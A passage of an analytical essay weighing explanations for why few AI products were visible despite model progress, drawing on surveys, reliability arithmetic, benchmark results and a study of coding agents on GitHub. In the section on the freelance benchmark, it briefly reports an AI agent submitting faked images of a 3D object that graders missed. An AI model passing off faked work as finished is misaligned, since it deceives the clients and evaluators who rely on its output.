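Alan Turing had made a related observation in a 1948 report, which Proudfoot quotes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. If we can explain and predict how something behaves, Turing wrote, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". The same object could therefore seem intelligent to one person but not to another who had found out its rules. But Turing was writing about how people react to machines, several years before the field had a name, so Raphael's remark is the earliest traceable source for the AI effect.

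Under Raphael's definition, no product could satisfy the people who ask where the AI is. If AI means problems that computers can't yet solve properly, no working product contains any, even in a world full of household robots. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so the complaint is no evidence about progress. Rapaport's collection includes a 1994 newsgroup post in which a Sun Microsystems engineer, who called his own definition of AI cynical, claimed that windows, menus and the mouse had once counted as an AI technique. The idea was that a menu lists the words a computer understands. On that account, many office workers in 1994 were using AI without knowing it.

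But most people who ask the question don't define AI this way. Altair named the products he expected, and Slatton specified a date, a price and a standard of quality for his audiobook. A later product can meet such expectations whether or not people call it AI.

The AI effect also seems weaker than the saying implies. For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% mentioned chatbots and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Chatbots had been in wide use for more than three years by then and people still called them AI, though they may eventually stop.

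Firms can also apply the label too widely. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it doesn't. A useful list of AI products therefore has to describe what each one does, because manufacturers' and customers' use of the label is a poor guide, whether they apply it or leave it off.

### Whether people recognise the AI they use

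The polling company Gallup tried to measure how much AI goes unnoticed. In its survey, 36% of US adults said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 50% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure (Maese, *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*). Gallup also asked about six types of product: voice assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shopping. In the same week, 99% had used at least one and 83% at least four. Half of those who had said "no" had used five or six. The survey covered 3,975 adults, who answered between 26 November and 4 December 2024, and its margin of error was at most 2.6 percentage points (Gallup, 2025).

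Gallup concluded that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it. This figure is probably too high, because it includes the 14% who said they weren't sure, which is a reasonable answer. It also counts everyone who opened a weather app or watched a streaming service as an AI user. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", and a person could reasonably doubt that a weather app qualifies.

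Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are a fairer test, since most people imagine AI as something like a machine that answers spoken questions. Maese reports that 35% of the people who said "no" had used one that week, as had 47% of those who weren't sure. Multiplying by the size of each group gives 17.5% and 6.6% of all adults, or about 24% together. Half of all adults had used an assistant, so nearly half of those users did not say that they had used an AI product. This estimate is more cautious than Gallup's, but it still suggests that people fail to notice much of the AI they use.

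A second study, *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), compared the public with AI experts. It found that 79% of the experts thought people in the United States interacted with AI several times a day or more. In Pew Research Center's August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults, only 27% thought they did so themselves. The experts were giving an opinion about other people's habits, so the 52-point gap does not measure hidden use.

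In the February 2026 survey, 36% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day. Some of the increase may come from people noticing more of the AI around them, but chatbots had also become much more popular in the meantime, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they don't, and 10% didn't know whether they had. The questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026) explained that some thermostats, such as Google Nest, learn patterns on their own to adjust the temperature. Of the people with a thermostat, 13% said theirs used AI, 83% said it didn't, and 4% weren't sure. Pew had no way to check these answers, but far fewer people were unsure than in Gallup's survey, perhaps because some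 of the confusion is about the word "AI" and not about the devices.

### What embedded AI implies for forecasts

These surveys support Gwern on one important point, that what people notice is a poor measure of what they use. Anyone who concludes from their own impressions that AI is hardly used is probably wrong.

The effect on a forecast is smaller. In the invented example used earlier, finding no visible products lowered someone's belief in the near-term claim from 50% to 40%. That person put the chance of finding no visible products, if the claim is true, at 60%. Suppose they raise it to 80% after learning how much AI existing products contain without users noticing. Their belief then falls only from 50% to 47%. Gwern's answer removes most of the evidence against the claim without adding evidence for it.

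The embedded AI of 2022 is very little evidence that AI able to do most intellectual work was close, because it was narrow. A program that recognises a phone owner's face can't translate a web page, and a traffic model can't do either. A phone with twenty separate programs for twenty small tasks might exist whether or not more general AI was close. Suppose widespread embedded AI had a 95% chance of existing by 2022 if general AI was close, and a 90% chance if it wasn't. Finding embedded AI would then raise a 50% belief that general AI was close to only about 51%.

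Translation is a partial exception. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Work on translation, an ordinary phone feature, therefore contributed to much more general AI. A forecaster could have learned this from the research, but was unlikely to learn it from using the feature.

By 2026, not all embedded AI was narrow. The summaries above search results, for example, come from language models that can do many other things, so the summaries are better evidence of general ability than a spam filter is.

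Some of the AI of 2022 may also have been out of sight because it wasn't good enough for a more prominent job. Gwern's critic had heard from developers at Google that the company once encouraged teams to design apps around AI, and that the approach failed. Most of the models worked badly on anything unlike their training data. They were so unreliable that engineers could use them only where mistakes didn't matter much, or where ordinary software could take over. This account is second-hand.

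## Second explanation: the models are not reliable enough for products

Products may also be missing because the models fail too often for anyone to sell their work. Of the three main explanations, only this one supports the pessimistic conclusion about AI progress. If the AI is already inside the phone, or if firms are slow to build on it, the models could be excellent and products would still seem to be missing. But if the models can't do the work dependably, people were right to take the missing products as a sign that the models lack ability.

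Several people who answered Altair in April 2022 thought the models were not reliable enough for products. One said that a fridge that works 90% of the time is useless. Another had hoped that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, would become a personal tutor, but its answers to technical questions were wrong while sounding plausible to a novice. A third suspected that the models were less impressive than people claimed, and doubted that DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could draw the same character in three different scenes.

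### How errors compound

A phone that transcribes each digit correctly 99% of the time gets about one ten-digit phone number in ten wrong. Longer jobs fail much more often. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the result, then the chance of success is p^n.

| Success rate on each step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed | Steps at which the chance falls below half |
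|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time looks good in a demonstration but fails at almost two-thirds of 20-step jobs. The last column is more encouraging for developers. It shows that a model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle jobs about ten times as long.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, and usually neither is true. Suppose a model gets every step right on 95% of jobs and every step wrong on the other 5%. Its average success rate per step is still 95%, but it finishes 95% of jobs instead of 36%. Clustered errors are easier to tolerate, provided the user can tell which jobs are affected. But retrying doesn't help, because the model will fail at the same jobs every time.

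Correcting errors can make almost as much difference. If a system checks each step and repairs nine errors out of ten, an error rate of 5% falls to 0.5%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 90%, even though the underlying model is no better. But the check has to be good at noticing errors, and a model that misreads a floor plan may well misread it again when it reviews its own work.

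### How reliable people are

AI often has to match the reliability of the person who does the job now. In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance asked why self-driving cars seemed stuck when AI had progressed very fast with text and images. Google's self-driving project was then thirteen years old, and its cars were still not in large-scale use. Vance argued that benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure average performance, while a self-driving car has to match people's worst-case performance.

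The essay uses driving to estimate human worst-case performance. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal. Redwood Research, a group that was working on worst-case performance, had reached about 99.997% reliability with its text models, or roughly one failure in 33,000. That is very good for machine learning, but the failure rate is still about 300,000 times the driver's.

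Vance added that each extra "nine" of reliability typically takes about the same amount of engineering effort. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%, but remove only a tenth as many errors. Vance had run into this problem while working on an AI system for the McDonald's drive-through. Its language model wasn't allowed to generate any text, so people had to approve every line of dialogue in advance and build it in by hand.

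The figure for drivers probably overstates their reliability because, as one reader of the essay pointed out, they can correct most bad decisions with the next one. If only one decision in 1,000 leaves no second chance, then one in 10 million of those decisions is fatal, which is far less impressive. Another reader recalled that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. Road design and safety rules also help keep fatal driving errors rare.

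These objections weaken the estimate, but developers may also be able to use them. If people are reliable largely because they catch their mistakes, and because others have arranged the work so that mistakes are survivable, a developer can try to copy both. One reader proposed letting a program that reads handwritten digits answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2%, and guessed that this would bring it to six or seven nines. Another doubted that this would work for harder tasks without a lot of engineering for each.

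### Where mistakes are cheap

If reliability is the obstacle, AI should spread first to places where errors do little harm. Someone replying to Altair in 2022 observed that the useful products so far were in areas where people could check results easily and test safely, and where small failures didn't matter. An advertising system only has to choose better on average. A programmer in the same discussion enjoyed using an editor that suggested code, and had once seen it guess an entire line of about 120 characters. It never did the tricky parts, but its wrong suggestions did almost no harm.

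The same idea helps explain why AI could do an hour's programming before it could book flights, when a commenter in the *AI Timelines* discussion had expected the reverse. A faulty program often produces an error message, and the AI can try again, whereas a ticket for the wrong day costs money. Another person who answered Altair expected AI research itself to be the first big use, because research tolerates errors better than most jobs do. Kokotajlo had reached a similar conclusion for different reasons.

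### Hanson's case for simple statistics

Hanson had given a different reason for pessimism in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (2016). He said that most firms had little use for the new methods, not that the methods failed. He quoted a computer scientist's opinion that most firms wanting advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression is the standard method for fitting a straight line to data, such as a café's ice cream sales against the temperature.

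He compared deep learning to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes. Such an invention would make for vivid demonstrations, but the total gain would be modest because most of the value of pipes is in small ones. He thought most of the value of prediction likewise came from simple methods applied to small datasets, while deep learning needed plentiful data and scarce specialists. Firms were using it on problems where it didn't fit because it was fashionable, and he had heard that most of these attempts produced less value than the old methods would have.

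Hanson also said what he would expect to see if he were wrong. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in 2013 that computers put about 47% of US jobs at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson argued that if deep learning were the start of automation on that scale, attempts to apply it should be succeeding at an awe-inspiring rate and creating huge new revenues across many fields. He allowed that self-driving cars might be a big exception.

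His essay was probably close to right about predicting things from a firm's own records. The technology company employee who reported gains of 1 or 2 percent over older methods in 2022 was describing much the same thing. The forecast in the essay's title was wrong, since the boom is far bigger ten years later. His claim that the technology couldn't remake the world economy in two decades is still open, because that period ends in 2036.

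He mainly failed to foresee that AI would do more than make predictions from a firm's data. Building a language model takes enormous amounts of data and many specialists, but the developer supplies both once. Even a small business can then use the model without any data of its own, as when a café owner uses it to write a menu.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test made of 240 small jobs of this kind, most of them collected from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, audio editing and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

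An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the job they had paid for. The score is the share of projects where a majority say yes. The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, so the verdicts don't depend much on who gives them.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, succeeded at six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so Manus mostly succeeded at cheaper jobs. The evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the deliverables, missing pieces in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Some agents drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next, much like the fault somebody had suspected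 in DALL·E 2 three years earlier.

Some of these failures show a lack of ability, since an agent that can only produce childlike drawings won't draw better by being more careful. Others look like lapses that a quick check would have caught. Mazeika and colleagues noted that many failures happened because agents couldn't check their work and fix mistakes, particularly in architecture, games and web development, where checking requires looking at the result or trying it out.

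The next large improvement came partly from adding such a check. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up from a previous best of 4.17%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for repairs until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The models were also newer, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the second agent.

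AI critics can't yet replace human ones. Xinzhiyuan reported that when the Center tried using AI to grade the projects, the AI graders overrated GPT-5.5's results nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D object, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D file. An AI critic tends to be bad at the same things as the AI whose work it checks, which limits how far we can rely on the correction arithmetic.

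Failed attempts also cost money. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it always spent the maximum, each acceptable result would cost about $950 at a 15.8% success rate and about $363 at 41.3%, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. A more reliable agent can therefore become a viable product without getting cheaper to run, although someone still has to review its work.

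That second success rate is based on a real result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, while its predecessor's closest rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

### Easy questions, asked again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability more directly, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each group is based on a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. The original question also had to be simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and surprising for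 a leading model to fail.

The researchers scored 18 models. The five best got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and given four tries, they succeeded at least once on every group. But when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, the five averaged only 85.8%. A drop like this shouldn't be surprising, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be correct only 89% of the time. Weaker models dropped much further, by as much as 80 percentage points.

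The best models had the capability these questions need but lacked consistency. Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models had gotten wrong, so an 86% score doesn't mean that the best models fail at one everyday question in seven. About 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where more time to reason helped far less than it did with text. That fits the failures on freelance projects, because an agent can't correct a house that changes shape between two pictures if it can't see the change.

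### What a reliability gap predicts

Even if unreliability was the main reason for the missing products, concluding that AI is far off requires assuming that models will stay unreliable. In October 2025, no product did most freelance projects because no agent could, but anyone who inferred that agents would still fail at nearly all of them a year later was wrong.

Products also lag behind improvements in the models. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and customers will pay only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time. The model starts with a 10% error rate on each step, and the rate halves every year. Its chance of finishing the job is 12% at the start, 36% after one year, then 60%, 78%, 88% and, after five years, 94%. Customers see no product until the fifth year, even though the error rate has been falling steadily.

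The 2025 freelance results contained a small example of progress that someone looking only at finished work would have missed. Besides deciding whether a client would accept the work, people compared pairs of AI attempts and chose the one that was closer to acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues found that newer models generally did better in these comparisons, even though every model still failed at more than 97% of projects.

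A sceptic can reasonably answer that the remaining errors may be the hardest to remove. Agents presumably complete the easier projects first, and the index leaves out work that involves talking to a client or belonging to a team. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that the research group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two scored 65% on average, which can still leave a colleague with a lot to do. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

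The weakness of this reply is that it could also have been made when agents completed only 2.5% of the projects. The remaining projects were the hardest then too, and agents went on to complete about two-fifths of them. The argument is stronger for some products than for others. A client who can look at a logo and reject it may be happy with an agent that succeeds half the time, but an AI replacing a surgeon would need many nines of reliability, and Vance gives good reasons to expect each additional nine to take work.

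We can't tell from the recent gains whether the last errors are unusually hard to eliminate, because agents are not yet close to them. The share of freelance projects that agents fail has fallen from 97.5% to 58.7%, but it would have to fall to 10% to reach even the first nine (90% reliability). If the sceptic is right, scores on the index should start rising more slowly well before then.

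## Third explanation: the steps between a capable model and a product people use

Even when a model is capable and reliable enough for a job, somebody still has to build a program around it, pay for the computing, accept the legal risk, check the output and find customers. Any of these steps can delay a product for years.

One of the people who answered Altair in 2022, a developer who helped run the forum where he had asked, thought Altair's third explanation was the most likely: turning an invention into a popular product takes a really long time. The developer gave the forum as an example. It had introduced a format for short posts a couple of years earlier, but users' profile pages still didn't show them, even though the developer thought the feature would take about a day to build and a week to review and add to the site. The team was small and always had other work, and its members disagreed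 about how much attention minor features deserved.

A large company can be slow too. The developer's friends all used to install f.lux, a program that makes screens less disruptive to sleep, and the developer couldn't understand why Apple didn't build this into its computers. A couple of years later, Apple did. Neither absence meant that the engineers were unable to build the feature.

The developer expected a program that used GPT to summarise research reports to be much harder to make than either, partly because the people who understood the models best were busy with the next research project. Because of the same experience, the developer also lengthened their forecast for AI. They thought most of the pieces of human-level AI probably existed already, but that putting them together would take two or three more steps, each with its own annoying engineering. Seven years therefore seemed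 to them more like a minimum, although some acquaintances treated it as the middle of the range.

### What has to happen once the model works

The first step is design, and a menu can be enough to keep people from using a capable model. In 2024, OpenAI added better models to ChatGPT, called "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Users could select one in a click or two, but almost a year later fewer than 1% did so on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. GPT-5 then picked a suitable model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically.

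Big companies find some of this easier because they already have users and data. Someone who replied to the forum developer predicted that large firms would therefore mostly add AI to existing products, while start-ups would have to make the completely new ones without those advantages. Google Photos, for example, could already find a picture of a passport when a user typed "passport", and a search for "animal" brought up fish in tanks and statues of men on horseback. If the prediction is right, the firms best placed to use a new model will tend to produce embedded AI.

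Running costs are a bigger problem for AI than for ordinary software, because every request to a language model uses a noticeable amount of computing. A hypothetical free app with a million users, each making ten requests a day at a fifth of a cent per request, would cost $20,000 a day to run, or $7.3 million a year. If advertising brought in $3 per user per year, the app would lose $4.3 million a year. But if the cost of a request halved every year, the same app would be profitable after two years, even with no improvement in the model's capabilities.

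Legal risk can stop a product that almost always works. Suppose an AI feature earns a firm 10 cents per use, and one use in a million leads to a lawsuit that costs $500,000. The expected legal cost is 50 cents per use, so the firm is better off without the feature. A start-up with little money may launch it anyway, since it can't lose more than it has. At a large firm, the manager who approves the launch will probably get a larger share of the blame for a disaster than of the profit from a success. Slatton guessed at this kind of explanation for the missing audiobook service.

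Doctors have especially strong reasons to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said they used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023. They attribute this restraint partly to malpractice law and the regulation of medical devices. The restraint is sometimes justified, because the legal risk can come from a tool being unreliable. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

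The next step is review. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe software development as a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to build, writing the code, and testing and answering for the result. They argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the other two mostly unchanged. They cite a 2019 paper on how developers spend their time, which found that coding's share ranged from 9% to 61% across studies. If coding takes 9% of a developer's time and a tool makes it instant, the same work takes 91% of the time, so the developer could get about 10% more done. At 61%, the developer could get 156% more done.

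Checking an agent's code also creates work that didn't exist before. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, developers saved only 44% of the code agents produced. AI can help with the checking, but the results so far are mixed. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, 28% of respondents used AI tools to review code, up from 17% a year earlier. Slightly more said AI made reviews slower (29%) than said it saved time (24%).

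Finally, a product needs users who keep using it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it had apparently grown only to 200 million a year later. The first users were people who would try anything with enough publicity. Getting a farm or a law firm to change how it works is slower, and by 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere make those changes.

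### Computers, electric motors and the four stages

Economists saw a similar gap with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had spent heavily on computers for years, but output per worker was still growing slowly.

The economic historian Paul David answered in 1990 with the example of electric power. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came in the 1920s, once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the work.

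David's history shows that a technology can work well for decades before most of its benefits appear, but it doesn't show that AI will take as long. A factory owner had to pay for a new building. An office can install new software in an afternoon, though retraining the staff will take longer. A sufficiently capable AI might also help a firm reorganise around it, which an electric motor couldn't do.

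Narayanan and Kapoor set out their version of this history in a 2025 essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but expect it to transform the economy over decades. Narayanan, in a talk titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gave an example of each stage, a way to measure it, and the things that slow it down:

| Stage | Example | Measured by | Slowed by |
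|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers all following the same ideas |
| Innovation, meaning products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | Unreliable models, and the last stretch of engineering |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation by organisations and society | Extremely personalised software | Economic statistics | Company structures, laws and customs |

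People who ask "Where's all the AI?" usually judge the first stage by what they can see of the third. Even a survey can make adoption look further along than it is. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but the same research estimated that its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown enormously since then, but the difference between having tried a tool and relying on it still matters.

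If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, missing products are very weak evidence of how fast AI's abilities are improving. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and interest in their essay rose, they told readers that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should affect whether anyone agreed with it. Their view does, however, support the narrower doubt that large economic effects are close. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

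Second Thoughts gives two replies that people who expect fast change might make. The first is that a flexible enough AI could adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to rearrange jobs around them. The second is that slow adoption by most firms may not matter if a few start-ups adopt AI quickly and take their customers, as Uber did to taxi companies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will go on behaving like past technologies. These replies are stronger for software and office work than for hospitals, where a newcomer still needs a licence.

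### Patel's objection: a capable worker would spread quickly

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks people use slow diffusion as an excuse, which Patel (2025) called "cope for missing capabilities" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He borrowed the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, without waiting decades for firms to reorganise. An AI as able as a person should integrate even more easily, since it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers could also copy an AI that had already proved itself, which would avoid the risk of hiring someone who turns out to be bad at the job.

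Patel concluded that truly humanlike AI would spread very quickly, since companies hire people all the time. He also concluded that firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for it, but they were paying far less. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the AI labs' revenue about four orders of magnitude lower. That exaggerates the gap, since a ten-thousandth of $30 trillion is $3 billion, and OpenAI alone took in more than that in 2025. Still, a gap of three orders of magnitude would support his argument almost as well.

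Patel thought the missing ability was learning on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him and an AI researcher that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that they could easily train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because her job contained a hundred such judgments and her laboratory prepared its slides differently from others. In his view, people are valuable because they pick such things up as they go, without anyone building a training programme for each. He had made a similar point in June for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), where he denied that the largest American firms were holding back because "the management is too stodgy".

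His argument works well against the claim that AI workers as good as people already existed in 2025 and customers were just slow to adopt them. It is less convincing as a general account of missing products. When firms hire people, they rely on contracts, references, professional licences, and the possibility of suing or sacking someone, all of which developed over centuries. Most of these would be missing for an equally able AI. People can also fail to use an ability that is readily available, as happened with ChatGPT's thinking models, though a person choosing from a menu is not much like a firm choosing staff.

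Patel's argument also leaves the near-term claim largely intact, because the absence of AI workers in 2025 is roughly what a believer would expect so far ahead of the predicted date. Patel expected such AI within a decade or two, mainly because he thought AI would need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. He used the lack of revenue to argue against forecasts of a few years, and it is reasonable evidence against them.

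Slow diffusion and weak AI ability are hard to separate in most industries because both result in few new products. They are easier to separate in software because developers adopted AI early, are mostly free of regulation, and leave detailed public records of their work.

### From 180% more commits to 30% more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used those records to follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. They combined the public data with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot, its AI coding assistant.

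The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which Copilot introduced in 2022, suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code in early 2025, write and edit whole files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed a few months later, are given a task and return finished changes.

Demirer and colleagues estimated what adopters of a tool would have done without it by matching each one with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. Someone who began using an agent in August 2025, for example, might be matched with someone from August 2024. They avoided comparisons within the same year because people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, and those who really don't use it may be less active for other reasons. Each earlier developer also had to have submitted work for review on the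 matching date, since people often pick up a new tool when they are about to be busy anyway.

The researchers then measured output at six points between typing code and publishing a program. Developers save related changes together as a "commit" and ask colleagues to check and accept a set of changes in a "pull request". Each project has its own folder on GitHub, and a release is a version of the project that its makers publish for others to use. The table gives the estimated change from each developer's earlier average, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

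| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

With all the tools, developers wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code, and their commits rose by about 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by about 50%, and releases rose by only 30%. The release figure excludes any effect of the autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves.

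The 180% is an average of each developer's percentage increase. Total output rose by less, because less active developers had much larger percentage gains. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more.

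The release figure is also less certain than the others. The researchers could calculate it only for people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. For autocomplete, that was about 3,500 developers, compared with 14,000 for commits. Part of the drop from commits to releases could therefore reflect different people rather than output lost between the two stages, although Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among developers at different levels of activity. The estimates also varied among supervised agents: Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the estimates for Copilot and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Releases rose gradually, which suggests that some of the new code had not yet been released.

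The researchers checked their method by applying it to two coding tools that don't use AI. They found that GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, and Docker may have caused some of that rise. The rise for supervised agents was much larger, at 109%, so most of it is probably a real effect.

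One result favours Patel. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits was fairly steady through the summer of 2025, then rose sharply within weeks of Anthropic releasing a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November. These developers already had the tool and knew how to use it, so the model's ability, rather than slow diffusion, had been holding them back.

### More apps, no more use

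Demirer and colleagues then asked whether the extra software reached anyone. They tracked new programs in Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store (which offers extensions for Google's browser) and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. The number of new programs rose in all of them except SourceForge. The increase was clearest in the App Store, where monthly arrivals at least doubled between early 2025 and April 2026.

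For the same three stores, the researchers also totaled the use each month's new apps got in their first three months. They counted downloads for Google Play and Chrome, and user ratings for the App Store, which doesn't publish downloads. Total early use did not rise in any store. From 2024 to 2025, it was roughly flat for phone apps and continued to fall for Chrome.

The share of new apps with hardly any audience grew. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. In the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

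There are two possible explanations for this, and the data can't distinguish between them. The additional apps may be poor. AI makes it easy to write and publish an app, but not to test it, polish it and work out what people want, and it may also lead people to publish ideas they would once have dropped. Or the apps may be fine but people don't find them, because neither the hours people spend on their phones nor the first page of search results grows with the number of apps.

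Demirer and colleagues go further and argue that the results rule out any large benefit to users, even from switching to apps that suit them better. The claim about switching seems too strong. When the share of apps that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten still rises if releases grow by more than half. App Store releases eventually grew by much more than that, so it is quite possible that more new apps than before are finding a small audience, with the same total use divided among them.

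The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Their data end in the first half of 2026, so people had little more than a year to discover software made with agents. Ratings and downloads only roughly measure how much a free app is worth to its users. Some of the new apps may exist because of demand for AI features rather than because coding got easier. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which is a large part of the industry and the part consumers are least likely to see. Because it counts only new apps, it can't show whether the old ones got better, which was p-o's complaint.

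### Why seventeen times the code yields so few releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of production in stages. At each stage, developers combine the previous stage's output with further human effort, such as checking, deciding and fitting pieces together. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. This means that extra code is a poor replacement for someone to check it. If AI-written code became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, a firm minimising its costs would increase its ratio of code to human effort by only about 2.5%.

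A simplified case with one stage and equal weights shows what this implies. Let X be the AI's output, H the human effort and Y the finished work:

Y = (0.5·X^-3 + 0.5·H^-3)^(-1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. X and H both start at 1, so Y is also 1. X then increases while H stays the same.

| AI output X | First term, 0.5·X^-3 | Second term, 0.5·H^-3 | Finished work Y |
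|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.5 | 1.26 |

Doubling the AI's output raises finished work by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises finished work by 26%. As X grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and leaves only the human term, so even an infinitely productive coding agent could not raise Y above the cube root of 2, or about 1.26.

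The version that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the data has five such stages after the writing of code, and gives the earlier stage's output a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. They fitted it to autocomplete alone, because autocomplete helps only with typing code and so enters at a single point. Starting from the measured 228% increase in lines of code, their formula gives these gains:

| Measure | Gain in the model | Measured gain |
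|---|---|---|
| Files | 55% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
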